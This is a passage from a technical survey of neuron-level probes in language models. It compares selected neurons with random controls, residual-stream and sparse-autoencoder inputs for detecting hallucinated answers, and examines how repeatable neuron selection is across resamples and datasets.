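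The random set has to be the same size as the selected set, since accuracy usually rises with the number of neurons, whichever they are. If most of the selected neurons are in late layers and the random set is drawn from the whole model, the selected set may be more accurate only because late layers are more informative. A layer-matched random set, with as many neurons from each layer as the selected set, rules this out. But because both sets are then spread across layers in the same way, comparing them can't show whether selecting from those layers improved accuracy.

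A single random set can score unusually high or low by chance, especially if it is small, so it is better to draw many and see where the selected set ranks among them. If the selected set beats all of 250 random sets, the probability that one more random set would also have beaten them all is 1 in 251, or about 0.4%.

### Hallucination neurons against random sets

Gao and colleagues report some of the largest gaps between selected and random neurons. They applied L1 selection to contribution scores from the answer tokens, using only TriviaQA questions that the model answered consistently. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1, which keeps the model's natural randomness, and did not count refusals as wrong answers.

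The test did not use the consistency filter. Besides TriviaQA, it covered general questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap" (NonExist). Half of the test answers were false, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for the selected neurons and then for an equal number of random neurons. The neuron counts are estimates based on the models' sizes and the rounded shares that were published.

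| Model | Neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | about 160 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | about 13 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | about 35 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | about 240 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
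| Llama-3.1-8B | about 9 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 23 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons do better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On TriviaQA, the difference is between 14.0 and 19.9 percentage points. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on NonExist, where the selected neurons do worse than both random neurons and guessing. At its existing cut-off, the classifier using those selected neurons flagged truthful responses more often than invented ones.

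With Mistral-7B, random neurons reach 80.9% on NonExist, compared with 61.7% on TriviaQA. A truthful response to a question about an invented medicine presumably admits that the medicine is unknown, while a false one describes it. A classifier could do well on NonExist by distinguishing refusals from answers, which is easier than distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The table gives one score for each random set and no spread across draws. The Llama-3.1-8B set has about nine neurons, so another draw might have scored several points higher or lower. But chance can't plausibly explain gains of 14 points or more in all six models. The published description of the random sets also doesn't mention matching them by layer, so part of the gain may come from choosing better layers rather than better neurons within them.

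### A budget sweep in one layer

Vankadaru and colleagues tested the same idea on medical questions and found that the advantage of selected neurons over random ones disappeared quickly as the number of neurons grew. They used three medical models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 21,000 answers from each. For each model, they took the layer where a probe worked best, ranked its neurons by folded AUROC and trained a logistic regression on the top k. They drew the random sets of neurons from the same layer.

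Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. Random sets caught up at around 300 neurons, and both peaked between roughly 300 and 750 before declining. The table compares the best selected result with 500 random neurons, the whole layer, and the first principal component, the direction along which the layer's activations vary most.

| Model | Best selected | Random 500 | Whole layer | First component |
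|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.773 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.858 | 0.815 | 0.791 |

Before rounding, the best selected result beats the random sets by 0.0016 to 0.0069 AUROC. The 95% confidence interval for each AUROC extends about 0.006 to either side, although comparing the sets on the same examples would be more precise than these separate intervals suggest. L1 selection kept thousands of neurons per layer, yet it scored below 500 random neurons in BioMistral and Llama and only slightly above them in the other two models.

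The first component explains why random neurons catch up with selected ones. It accounts for 48% to 77% of the layer's variance, and in three of the four models it alone detects false answers almost as well as 500 neurons. If most neurons partly follow one shared signal, a classifier can estimate that signal from almost any few hundred of them, as the earlier formula for redundant neurons predicts. Some of the shared signal may only identify which dataset a question came from, a confound that matters for transfer to other data. The best single neuron in each model has a Cohen's d between 0.92 and 1.28, which would give an AUROC of at least 0.74 if its values were Gaussian, so finding a good neuron helps a lot when the classifier can use only a few.

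In every model, a classifier trained on the whole layer does worse than one trained on 500 of its neurons. The whole layer contains at least as much information as any part of it, so the cause must be the classifier. In five-fold cross-validation, each fit had about 16,800 examples for up to 14,336 weights, so the classifier could easily fit noise. A stronger regularisation penalty might have removed the decline.

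These results also affect how to interpret the claim that fewer than 0.1% of neurons predict hallucinations. In Llama-3.1-8B, 300 neurons are about 0.07% of the total. If 300 random neurons from a suitable layer detect false answers nearly as well as the best selected set, the small percentage is no evidence that the selected neurons are special.

### Random neurons from the whole model

Derogar Odolou and colleagues ran several controls on their NeuroActiSep score, which multiplies a neuron's difference in class means by the length of its output vector. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and selected as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. This gave 4,096 neurons for Mistral and Llama and 3,584 for Qwen, less than 1% of each model's feed-forward neurons. The table shows the AUROC of a linear classifier on CounterFact, the dataset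 used for selection, with neurons selected separately in each training fold.

| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-scoring but variable | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest-scoring | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets beat the selected set on average in all three models. The gap is only 0.004 for Mistral, but the random draws vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for Mistral, 0.005 for Qwen and 0.003 for Llama. The selected set is therefore below the random average by about two standard deviations for Mistral, three for Qwen and five for Llama. For Llama, nearly any random draw of this size would have beaten the highest-scoring neurons.

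The lowest-scoring neurons perform near chance, even though random ones do well. Scale may be one reason. The linear classifier penalised large weights and its inputs were not standardised, so neurons with tiny values could contribute little even if they were informative. Derogar Odolou and colleagues checked this using neurons with scores in the lower half but variability in the upper half. These did somewhat better than the lowest-scoring neurons but still far worse than random ones.

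So the score does separate poor neurons from useful ones. But a random set of 4,096 still contains enough useful neurons, about 2,000 from the upper half of the ranking, and they come from every part of the model. The highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the upper layers, where many of them probably carry the same information. Selecting 1% of the neurons in each layer worked about as well as selecting globally, even at half the model's depth, with only half as many neurons.

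To test smaller sets of neurons, Derogar Odolou and colleagues kept the neuron ranking from CounterFact and trained new classifiers on two other question sets. They compared the top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons with 250 layer-matched random sets of each size. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, with the largest margins for the smallest sets. Classifiers performed at or near their best with 256 neurons, where Qwen's and Llama's peaked, while Mistral's peaked at 512.

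The results were weaker on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Mistral's selected neurons beat the random average up to a budget of 64 neurons, and Llama's beat it slightly up to 128. Qwen's never beat it. TruthfulQA has only about 800 questions, compared with nearly 10,000 in the TriviaQA test. Each AUROC for Qwen has a sampling error of about 0.02, so the test could have missed a small advantage, though it would probably have detected one as large as that on TriviaQA with very few neurons.

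Random neurons can do better than the selected neurons in one comparison and worse in the other because the two controls test different things. Comparison with uniform random sets tests the whole selection, including its preference for upper layers. Layer-matched random sets have the same preference, so comparison with them tests only the choice of neurons within each layer. The preference for upper layers probably hurt performance, since in five of six combinations of model and question set, the best classifiers used a ranking restricted to the first half or first three quarters of the layers.

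### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the number of neurons used. For four of the six models they tested, Gao and colleagues used fewer than 40 neurons, and the other two research groups also found that selection helps in that range. The results for Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-27B are harder to reconcile. Their selected sets, of about 160 and 240 neurons, still led by 16.7 and 18.4 points on TriviaQA, while Vankadaru and colleagues found almost no advantage with that many neurons.

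The source of the random neurons could explain part of this. Vankadaru and colleagues drew theirs from the most informative layer, while a uniform draw from the whole model includes many neurons from early layers, where Derogar Odolou and colleagues found little information about upcoming errors. A uniform set of 240 may therefore contain far fewer useful neurons than 240 from one good layer, though the loss hardly matters with 4,096 neurons.

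The criteria also differ in how they treat duplicates. L1 selection tends to skip them, while folded AUROC and the NeuroActiSep score can fill a list with near-copies. NeuroActiSep can also favour noisy neurons with long output vectors, because it does not divide by the spread of their values. Its top 4,096 neurons did worse than random ones, which is evidence against this score when selecting that many neurons, but does not show that every other criterion would also do worse than random selection.

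Token position may also affect how much selected neurons outperform random ones. Gao and colleagues read the neurons on the answer tokens, while the other two groups read them at the end of the prompt. The signal at the end of the prompt may be broad, such as how unfamiliar the question is, and broad signals are likely to reach many neurons. During the answer, fewer neurons could carry the useful signal. This is a guess, because none of the three studies measured the advantage over random neurons at both positions.

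When Vankadaru and colleagues replaced raw values in the activation record with contribution scores, the advantage of selected neurons rose in all four models, though only slightly in Meditron, to between 0.0075 and 0.0130. Gao and colleagues also used contribution scores, which may partly explain their results, but the effect is much too small to explain them alone.

To compare the gaps, we first need to convert accuracy to AUROC. Under the Gaussian assumptions used earlier, accuracies of 78.4% and 61.7% correspond to AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.66 if each classifier uses the best possible cut-off. The cut-offs may not be the best possible here, because only a quarter of the training rows were positive, compared with half of the test answers. Unless the fit corrected for this, both classifiers would label too few answers false, and the weaker one would lose more accuracy. If the cut-offs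 suited the training rows, the AUROCs would be about 0.91 and 0.77. This would reduce the gap for Mistral-7B from 0.20 to 0.14, still more than ten times the largest gap in the medical models.

The tasks may differ in how widely the useful information is spread across neurons. In the SPIN experiments on film reviews, 4,800 random neurons still scored almost four points lower than 4,800 selected ones, so 300 random neurons are not always enough to match selected ones. The evidence from several models and tasks supports selection when the number of neurons is small. With a few hundred neurons or more, the benefit of selection depends on details that differ between the studies, so each new application needs its own comparison with random neurons.

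### Whole layers and the residual stream

A researcher who wants an accurate classifier can also skip neuron selection and train a probe on the residual stream. It has only a few thousand numbers per token and already contains the output of every earlier layer. Derogar Odolou and colleagues made this comparison with equal numbers of inputs, using both a linear classifier and a small neural network with three hidden layers. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA at the last prompt token:

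| Input | Classifier | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | Linear | 0.802 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
| Final residual stream | Linear | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Selected neurons | Neural network | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Final residual stream | Neural network | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.820 |

The choice of classifier affects the score more than the choice of input. Replacing the linear classifier with the neural network raises the residual stream's score by 0.064 to 0.119, while replacing the residual stream with selected neurons changes the score by at most 0.040. Some of the improvement may come from preprocessing, because only the neural network's inputs were standardised.

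This weakens one of the paper's most striking results, that a linear classifier using 16 selected neurons beat one using the entire final residual stream on TriviaQA. The residual stream contained considerably more information than the linear classifier extracted from it. The result shows that a very small set of neurons can be useful, but it doesn't show that the few thousand numbers in the residual stream are useless.

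Because a probe may work better on a layer other than the last, Derogar Odolou and colleagues also used CounterFact to choose a better layer for each model, then selected neurons only from layers up to that point. With the neural network, the selected neurons scored 0.828 on TriviaQA for Mistral, 0.846 for Qwen and 0.821 for Llama, compared with 0.826, 0.836 and 0.818 for the residual stream. On TruthfulQA, the neurons scored higher for Qwen and Llama but lower for Mistral. Overall, the two inputs were about equally accurate, with the neurons slightly ahead.

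Selection doesn't explain that advantage, because on CounterFact neurons chosen uniformly at random also beat the final residual stream by 0.026 to 0.032 with the same linear classifier. The benefit seems to come from reading hidden units at many depths, where useful values may be easier for a simple classifier to use than after later layers have added to the stream.

Classifiers using either kind of input detect errors better than baselines that use the model's own output. On TriviaQA, one baseline used the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer, and another asked the model whether its answer was true. The better of these reached an AUROC of 0.730 for Mistral, 0.749 for Qwen and 0.763 for Llama, compared with at least 0.830 for the neural network using selected neurons.

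For the medical model PMC-LLaMA, Vankadaru and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.767 for their neuron probe and 0.266 for a baseline that uses the probability of the generated tokens. The baseline is well below chance, so reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.734. The probe would still be better, but by about 0.03 rather than 0.50.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Neurons and residual-stream coordinates come with the model. Sparse autoencoders produce a new set of features by training a separate network on the model's activations. For an activation vector x, a common version computes

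f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W_dec f + b₁

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b₁ and b₂ are vectors learned in training. The list f is usually much longer than x, but training favours solutions in which only a few of its entries are above zero while x̂ stays close to x. Each entry is a feature, and ideally each feature stands for one concept. A researcher can score and select these features exactly as one would neurons.

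If the features do match concepts, a small set of them should make a good classifier, especially when training data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 two-class datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page or which sport an athlete plays. They mainly used activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They chose the 16 or 128 features whose mean activations differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

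They compared the sparse-autoencoder classifiers with five methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, they picked the best of the five on validation data and recorded its test score. They then repeated this with the sparse-autoencoder classifiers added as options. Choosing on validation data avoids reporting whichever of many autoencoders happened to do best on the test data.

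With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets. This slightly lowered average test performance, so those classifiers' validation scores had been misleadingly high. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class as rare as 5% of the data, and flipping up to half of the labels. On average, adding the features did not meaningfully improve performance under any of these conditions.

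The experiment did not include feed-forward neurons, so it can't settle whether neurons or sparse-autoencoder features make better inputs. It does show that interpretable features are not automatically better for prediction. Prediction was better with larger sets of features and with autoencoders that allowed more features to be active at once. Both findings suggest that forcing the information into very few features makes prediction worse.

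Later work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, found a similar trade-off. In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe on sparse-autoencoder features was less accurate than one on the residual stream, but it was easier to inspect because its weight was concentrated on a few features. The residual-stream probe spread small weights over thousands of coordinates. Concentrated weights alone don't show that the information is absent elsewhere.

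Features need random controls as much as neurons do. Many features in a large dictionary stay at zero throughout a dataset, so a uniformly random set could fail only because most of its members never change. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 20 random features that are active in the data. It also compares the full activation with its first principal component alone and with the activation after that component is removed. These comparisons help separate the contribution of many specific features from that of one dominant direction, which was very important in the medical models.

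Some sparse-autoencoder features closely resemble individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained two autoencoders on the feed-forward output of one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. About 4.4% of the features were aligned with a single neuron's output vector (absolute cosine similarity above 0.5), and these accounted for 19.2% of feature activity. Of the neuron-like features in one autoencoder, 83.4% had a close match in the other, compared with 1.2% of the remaining features. Much of what both autoencoders found was therefore already available in the original neurons.

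Using neurons also avoids the errors that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, introduces. Arora and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations and may split one concept across several features. Training one also takes extra computation for each layer studied. The argument for using sparse autoencoders despite these drawbacks depends on the belief that neurons are too hard to interpret.

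### Whether selected neurons are readable

Experiments supported that belief. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studied the older model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 50 random neurons with 50 random sparse-autoencoder features. The neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features. If this were generally true, inspecting a short list of selected neurons would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

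In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

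Cammarata's explanation is that neurons often acquire new uses by extending old ones. One neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. Without this history, the neuron's uses look unrelated. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one defines a single job and whether one counts weak activations.

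Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents describe individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that activates only some of its feed-forward blocks ("experts") on each token. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. In a separate experiment, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

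These results apply mainly to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found easier to describe and more important to the model. But logistic regression uses a neuron's value on every example, which may be weak on most of them. A neuron could have a clear description of what makes it fire strongly and still enter the classifier because of small differences among weaker activations, which the description does not cover. Anyone interpreting a selected neuron should check which part of its range separates the classes.

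The sparsity result also varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still well above the 7.8% that was enough in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The number of neurons needed rises about twentyfold over the same range because the larger models have many more neurons, so a small percentage can still leave a person with a long list to read.

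Researchers have usually described neurons by the text that makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the name "John" both when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel, although the inputs have little in common. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

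Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even when information is spread across many of them. This fits the random controls, in which many different sets of neurons predict the same label. Even when a selected neuron has a clear description, the same information may also be found in other neurons.

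If neurons are readable, a researcher can also select them without recording their activations on labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similar-passage searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes description-based selection most useful when labels are unavailable. It also avoids choosing a neuron just because it happened to separate the classes in one labelled sample, though a misleading description can still lead to a poor choice.

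## Whether the same neurons are chosen again

Random controls test whether other neurons would predict the label as well as the selected ones. Another test is to repeat the selection on resampled data, on a different dataset or with a different criterion, and count how many of the same neurons are selected again. If few are, the selection depends partly on the data or the criterion, even if the classifier works well every time.

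Most studies report the Jaccard overlap, which is lower than the share of neurons that two sets have in common. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their neurons, the overlap is

J = s / (2 − s)

Two sets of equal size that share half their neurons have an overlap of 0.33, and two that share about 82% have an overlap of 0.7. A difference in size also lowers the overlap, so a set of 50 neurons that lies entirely inside a set of 500 has an overlap of only 0.1.

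### Five diagnostics for hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues tested their classifiers on several datasets, but Cavus and colleagues pointed out that they had not checked whether selection on those datasets would find the same neurons. In September 2026 they proposed five diagnostics for any claim that a behaviour depends on a few particular neurons:

- **Correlation:** find each selected neuron's highest absolute correlation with an unselected one. More than about 30% of neurons with a correlation above 0.7 is a warning sign.
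- **Resampling:** repeat the selection on at least five bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original examples with replacement. The average overlap between the resulting sets should be at least 0.7.
- **Change of penalty:** refit the classifier with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, and take the same number of top neurons. At least half of the L1 selection should be among them.
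- **Random interventions:** compare the effect of altering the selected neurons with that of altering random neurons from the same layers.
- **Other datasets and models:** repeat the selection from scratch elsewhere. An overlap near zero is a warning sign.

Cavus and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, with 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. In the main runs, L1 selection kept two to nine neurons. These sets detected false answers in all six combinations of model and dataset, with an AUROC between 0.612 and 0.974. They ran the first three diagnostics on Gemma only, and for TriviaQA they used a repeat run that kept ten neurons instead of nine.

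| Dataset | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 | Average overlap between resamples | Also in the L2 top list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

All three datasets fail all three diagnostics, although BioASQ misses the resampling threshold by only 0.01. Chance does not explain the high correlations, since even with 200 training examples, the highest correlation between one neuron and 348,160 independent Gaussian ones would be about 0.33. However, there is no comparison with unselected neurons, which may have just as many close substitutes.

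The resamples agreed more than the overlap of 0.45 suggests, since two resamples typically shared about 62% of their neurons. Two sets of four that share three neurons have an overlap of only 0.6, so they have to match exactly to pass. But any two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the original questions, so selections made on entirely new questions would probably agree less. Five resamples are also too few for a precise average.

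The L1 and L2 lists disagree largely because of the correlations between neurons, so the disagreement is not independent evidence. If ten nearly identical neurons share their weight equally, an unrelated neuron with a fifth of their combined weight would outrank all ten on the L2 list.

Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines without a theoretical basis, so the measured overlaps are more informative than the pass or fail verdicts. The overlaps come from a single model.

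### Transfer between sets that barely overlap

No neuron appeared in the Gemma sets for all three datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet every classifier did better than chance on the datasets it was not trained on:

| Trained on | Tested on | Shared neurons | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 4 | 0.868 | 0.781 |
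| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.626 | 0.502 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 1 | 0.721 | 0.653 |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 1 | 0.684 | 0.622 |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0 | 0.646 | 0.500 |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0 | 0.809 | 0.540 |

These results are compatible because a classifier transfers if its neurons still separate true from false answers in the new data, whether or not a new selection would pick them. Suppose 100 neurons are noisy copies of one signal, each with a d of 0.6 and with correlations of 0.16 between them, like the better copies in the earlier example. If selection on each dataset picks ten of them at random, the two groups share one neuron on average, an overlap of about 0.05. But if the signal is equally strong in both datasets, either group of neurons reaches an AUROC of about 0.80 on both.

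Low overlap therefore shows that other neurons could have been selected instead, not that the signal is false. Selecting useless neurons would also produce low overlap, but a classifier trained on them would score about 0.5 on new data. Derogar Odolou and colleagues similarly describe selected neurons as "efficient coordinates" for a compact classifier, not as the only neurons with information about hallucination.

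Overlap is also a poor guide to how well a classifier transfers. TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, but the AUROC was 0.868 when transferring in one direction and 0.626 in the other. The classifier trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ with no shared neurons. The one trained on BioASQ scored 0.969 on its own dataset but did poorly elsewhere, which suggests that it relied partly on something peculiar to those questions. Its balanced accuracy on the other two datasets was about 0.50, so its cut-off did no better than chance there.

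The scores also vary between runs. The NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.628 on its own dataset in one run and 0.702 in another. Cavus and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in L1 selection. The TriviaQA classifier scored higher on NQ-Open than either, at 0.721. Because the overlaps and the transfer scores come partly from different runs, they may be based on different sets of neurons.

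A few neurons recurred. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set shared three neurons, including this one. Two random sets of this size would almost never share even one, but random choice is a weak comparison because any selection favours neurons whose values vary enough to be useful, and the two models are closely related. Cavus and colleagues treat the recurring neurons as candidates for further experiments, because these neurons too may only represent groups of similar neurons.

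### Refitting and changes in measurement

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* tested the stability of L1 selection on a wider range of models and subjects. It refitted each classifier with five random seeds across 60 combinations of model, subject and prompting style. The average overlap was 0.467, with a range of 0.351 to 0.640. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.467 means that about 64% of the neurons are shared.

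They interpret the overlap as evidence of a real signal rather than an accident of random initialisation. But an L1-penalised logistic regression normally has a single best fit, so the starting point should not matter if fitting runs to completion. The differences must come from changes in the training examples, in which case the overlap measures sensitivity to the data, or from fits that stopped early, in which case it measures a numerical problem that more computation would fix.

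The researchers also conclude that different subjects involve different neurons, but they infer this from the classifiers' poor transfer between subjects and did not measure how much the selected neurons overlap. That overlap would need to be compared with the overlap found when refitting on the same subject. If two fits on the same subject overlap at 0.47, an overlap of 0.40 between subjects would be weak evidence of separate neurons.

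They draw a similar conclusion about chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers. With this prompting, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in one case and rose from 71 to 171 in another. But they chose the strength of the L1 penalty separately for each classifier, and that choice alone can change the number a lot.

Changing how neurons are measured changes the list more than refitting does. The top-50 lists that Vankadaru and colleagues obtained from raw values and from contribution scores had an overlap of only 0.01 to 0.04. The overlap was only slightly higher for the top 500, at 0.05 to 0.08, or roughly 45 to 70 shared neurons. That is about three to four times as many as two random sets of 500 from the same layer would share.

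The top-50 lists for the end of the prompt and the first generated token barely overlapped either (0.004 to 0.032), and the full rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.10. By contrast, the activations of the top 500 neurons at the two positions were very similar as a whole, according to centred kernel alignment (CKA). This measure compares two tables of activations for the same examples. In its usual linear form, with the average of each column set to zero,

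CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the tables and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tables are identical apart from rotation and scale. The four models scored between 0.86 and 0.95, and Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the same hallucination signal appears in different neurons at different positions.

But CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. If one shared direction accounted for half of the variance in each table and the other half were spread evenly over 50 unrelated directions, CKA would still be about 0.98. In these models the first principal component accounts for about half of a layer's variance or more, so that component alone could produce a high CKA, and it need not be specific to false answers.

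### Repeatability on other tasks

The highest overlap for L1 selection comes from *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, which used layer-output dimensions instead of feed-forward neurons. Across 15 fits for each text generator, the average overlap was between 0.67 and 0.76. However, the researchers had chosen the penalty and the sample size to make the selection stable. Under the weakest penalty they tried, the overlap was 0.10 to 0.21 with 500 texts and 0.44 to 0.54 with 7,500.

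Part of that increase is an artefact of the sampling. The samples came from a pool of about 10,000 texts per generator, so two samples of 500 had about 5% of their texts in common and two samples of 7,500 had about 75%. Very strong penalties can also make selection look stable. At the penalty finally chosen, fits on 500 texts kept no dimensions, and these empty sets counted as a perfect overlap of 1.

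The same study shows how unequal set sizes can make overlap low even when most of the smaller set is contained in the larger one. Its L1 and AUROC selections had an overlap of only 0.05 to 0.19, and the researchers concluded that the two criteria choose largely different dimensions. But for four of the six generators, the AUROC list was several times longer than the L1 list. For text written by GPT-4, L1 selection kept 74 dimensions and the AUROC rule kept 491, so an overlap of 0.127 means that about 64 of the 74 were on both lists. For MPT, Mistral and LLaMA, roughly two thirds or more of the L1 selection was also on the AUROC list. The selections did differ substantially for GPT-2, where each list had about 85 dimensions and they shared only about 15.

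Dimensions that recur across datasets may track a surface feature the datasets share. One dimension in BERT's last layer was in the stable sets for both GPT-4 and LLaMA, and its values correlated with average word length at 0.41 and 0.44. Another recurred for Mistral and Cohere and correlated with word length at −0.51 and −0.45. Word length may be a useful clue that a machine wrote a text, but it also varies with topic and style.

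Criteria that score neurons one at a time can be stable with little data. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the feed-forward neurons of Qwen3-4B by how consistently each contributes to its block's output on programming problems. It compared the top 1% of neurons in each layer chosen using part of the data with the top 1% chosen using all 378 problems. The overlap was 0.58 with ten problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300. These figures are somewhat inflated because the full set includes the problems in each smaller set.

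This criterion's task is also easier than a classifier's, because it uses no negative examples. A neuron that contributes consistently to all text will rank high every time. When the researchers suppressed the top five neurons in each layer, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 264% on the programming problems and by 741% on Wikipedia text. The ranking was stable but not specific to code, so they added a step to remove neurons that also rank high on general text.

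Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons from each layer can make the selection less stable. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looked for the parts of two protein language models that detect repeated sequences, in five runs with different random seeds. Of the neurons selected at least once, 36% were selected in at least four of the five runs for one model and 18% for the other. Attention heads, the separate units of the attention blocks, were selected more consistently. The researchers suggest that the fixed percentage added to the variation, and that some neurons mattered only for particular examples.

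In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) used the corrected firing-rate entropy to select language-specific neurons for 18 languages. Indonesian and Malay shared many neurons, as did French, Italian and Portuguese. Chance selection would not follow language families in this way. But Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili also shared neurons, although they are not closely related. Those neurons may respond to text that is rare in the training data.

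Agreement between criteria may also help identify useful neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that the language neurons selected by both its own criterion and the entropy criterion were the most effective.

Even high overlap does not show what the neurons respond to. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) selected units for each language from normal text and again from the same text with its words shuffled. The two selections overlapped heavily because the units hardly depended on word order, so it would be a mistake to call them neurons for a language's grammar.

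## Whether the chosen neurons work on other data

Resampling one dataset can't expose neurons that track a quirk of that dataset, but testing on different data can. Researchers do this in three ways:

- **Direct transfer** applies the same neurons and the same trained classifier to new data.
- **Retraining** keeps the neurons but fits a new classifier to them on the new data.
- **Fresh selection** runs the selection criterion again on the new data and compares the two lists of neurons.

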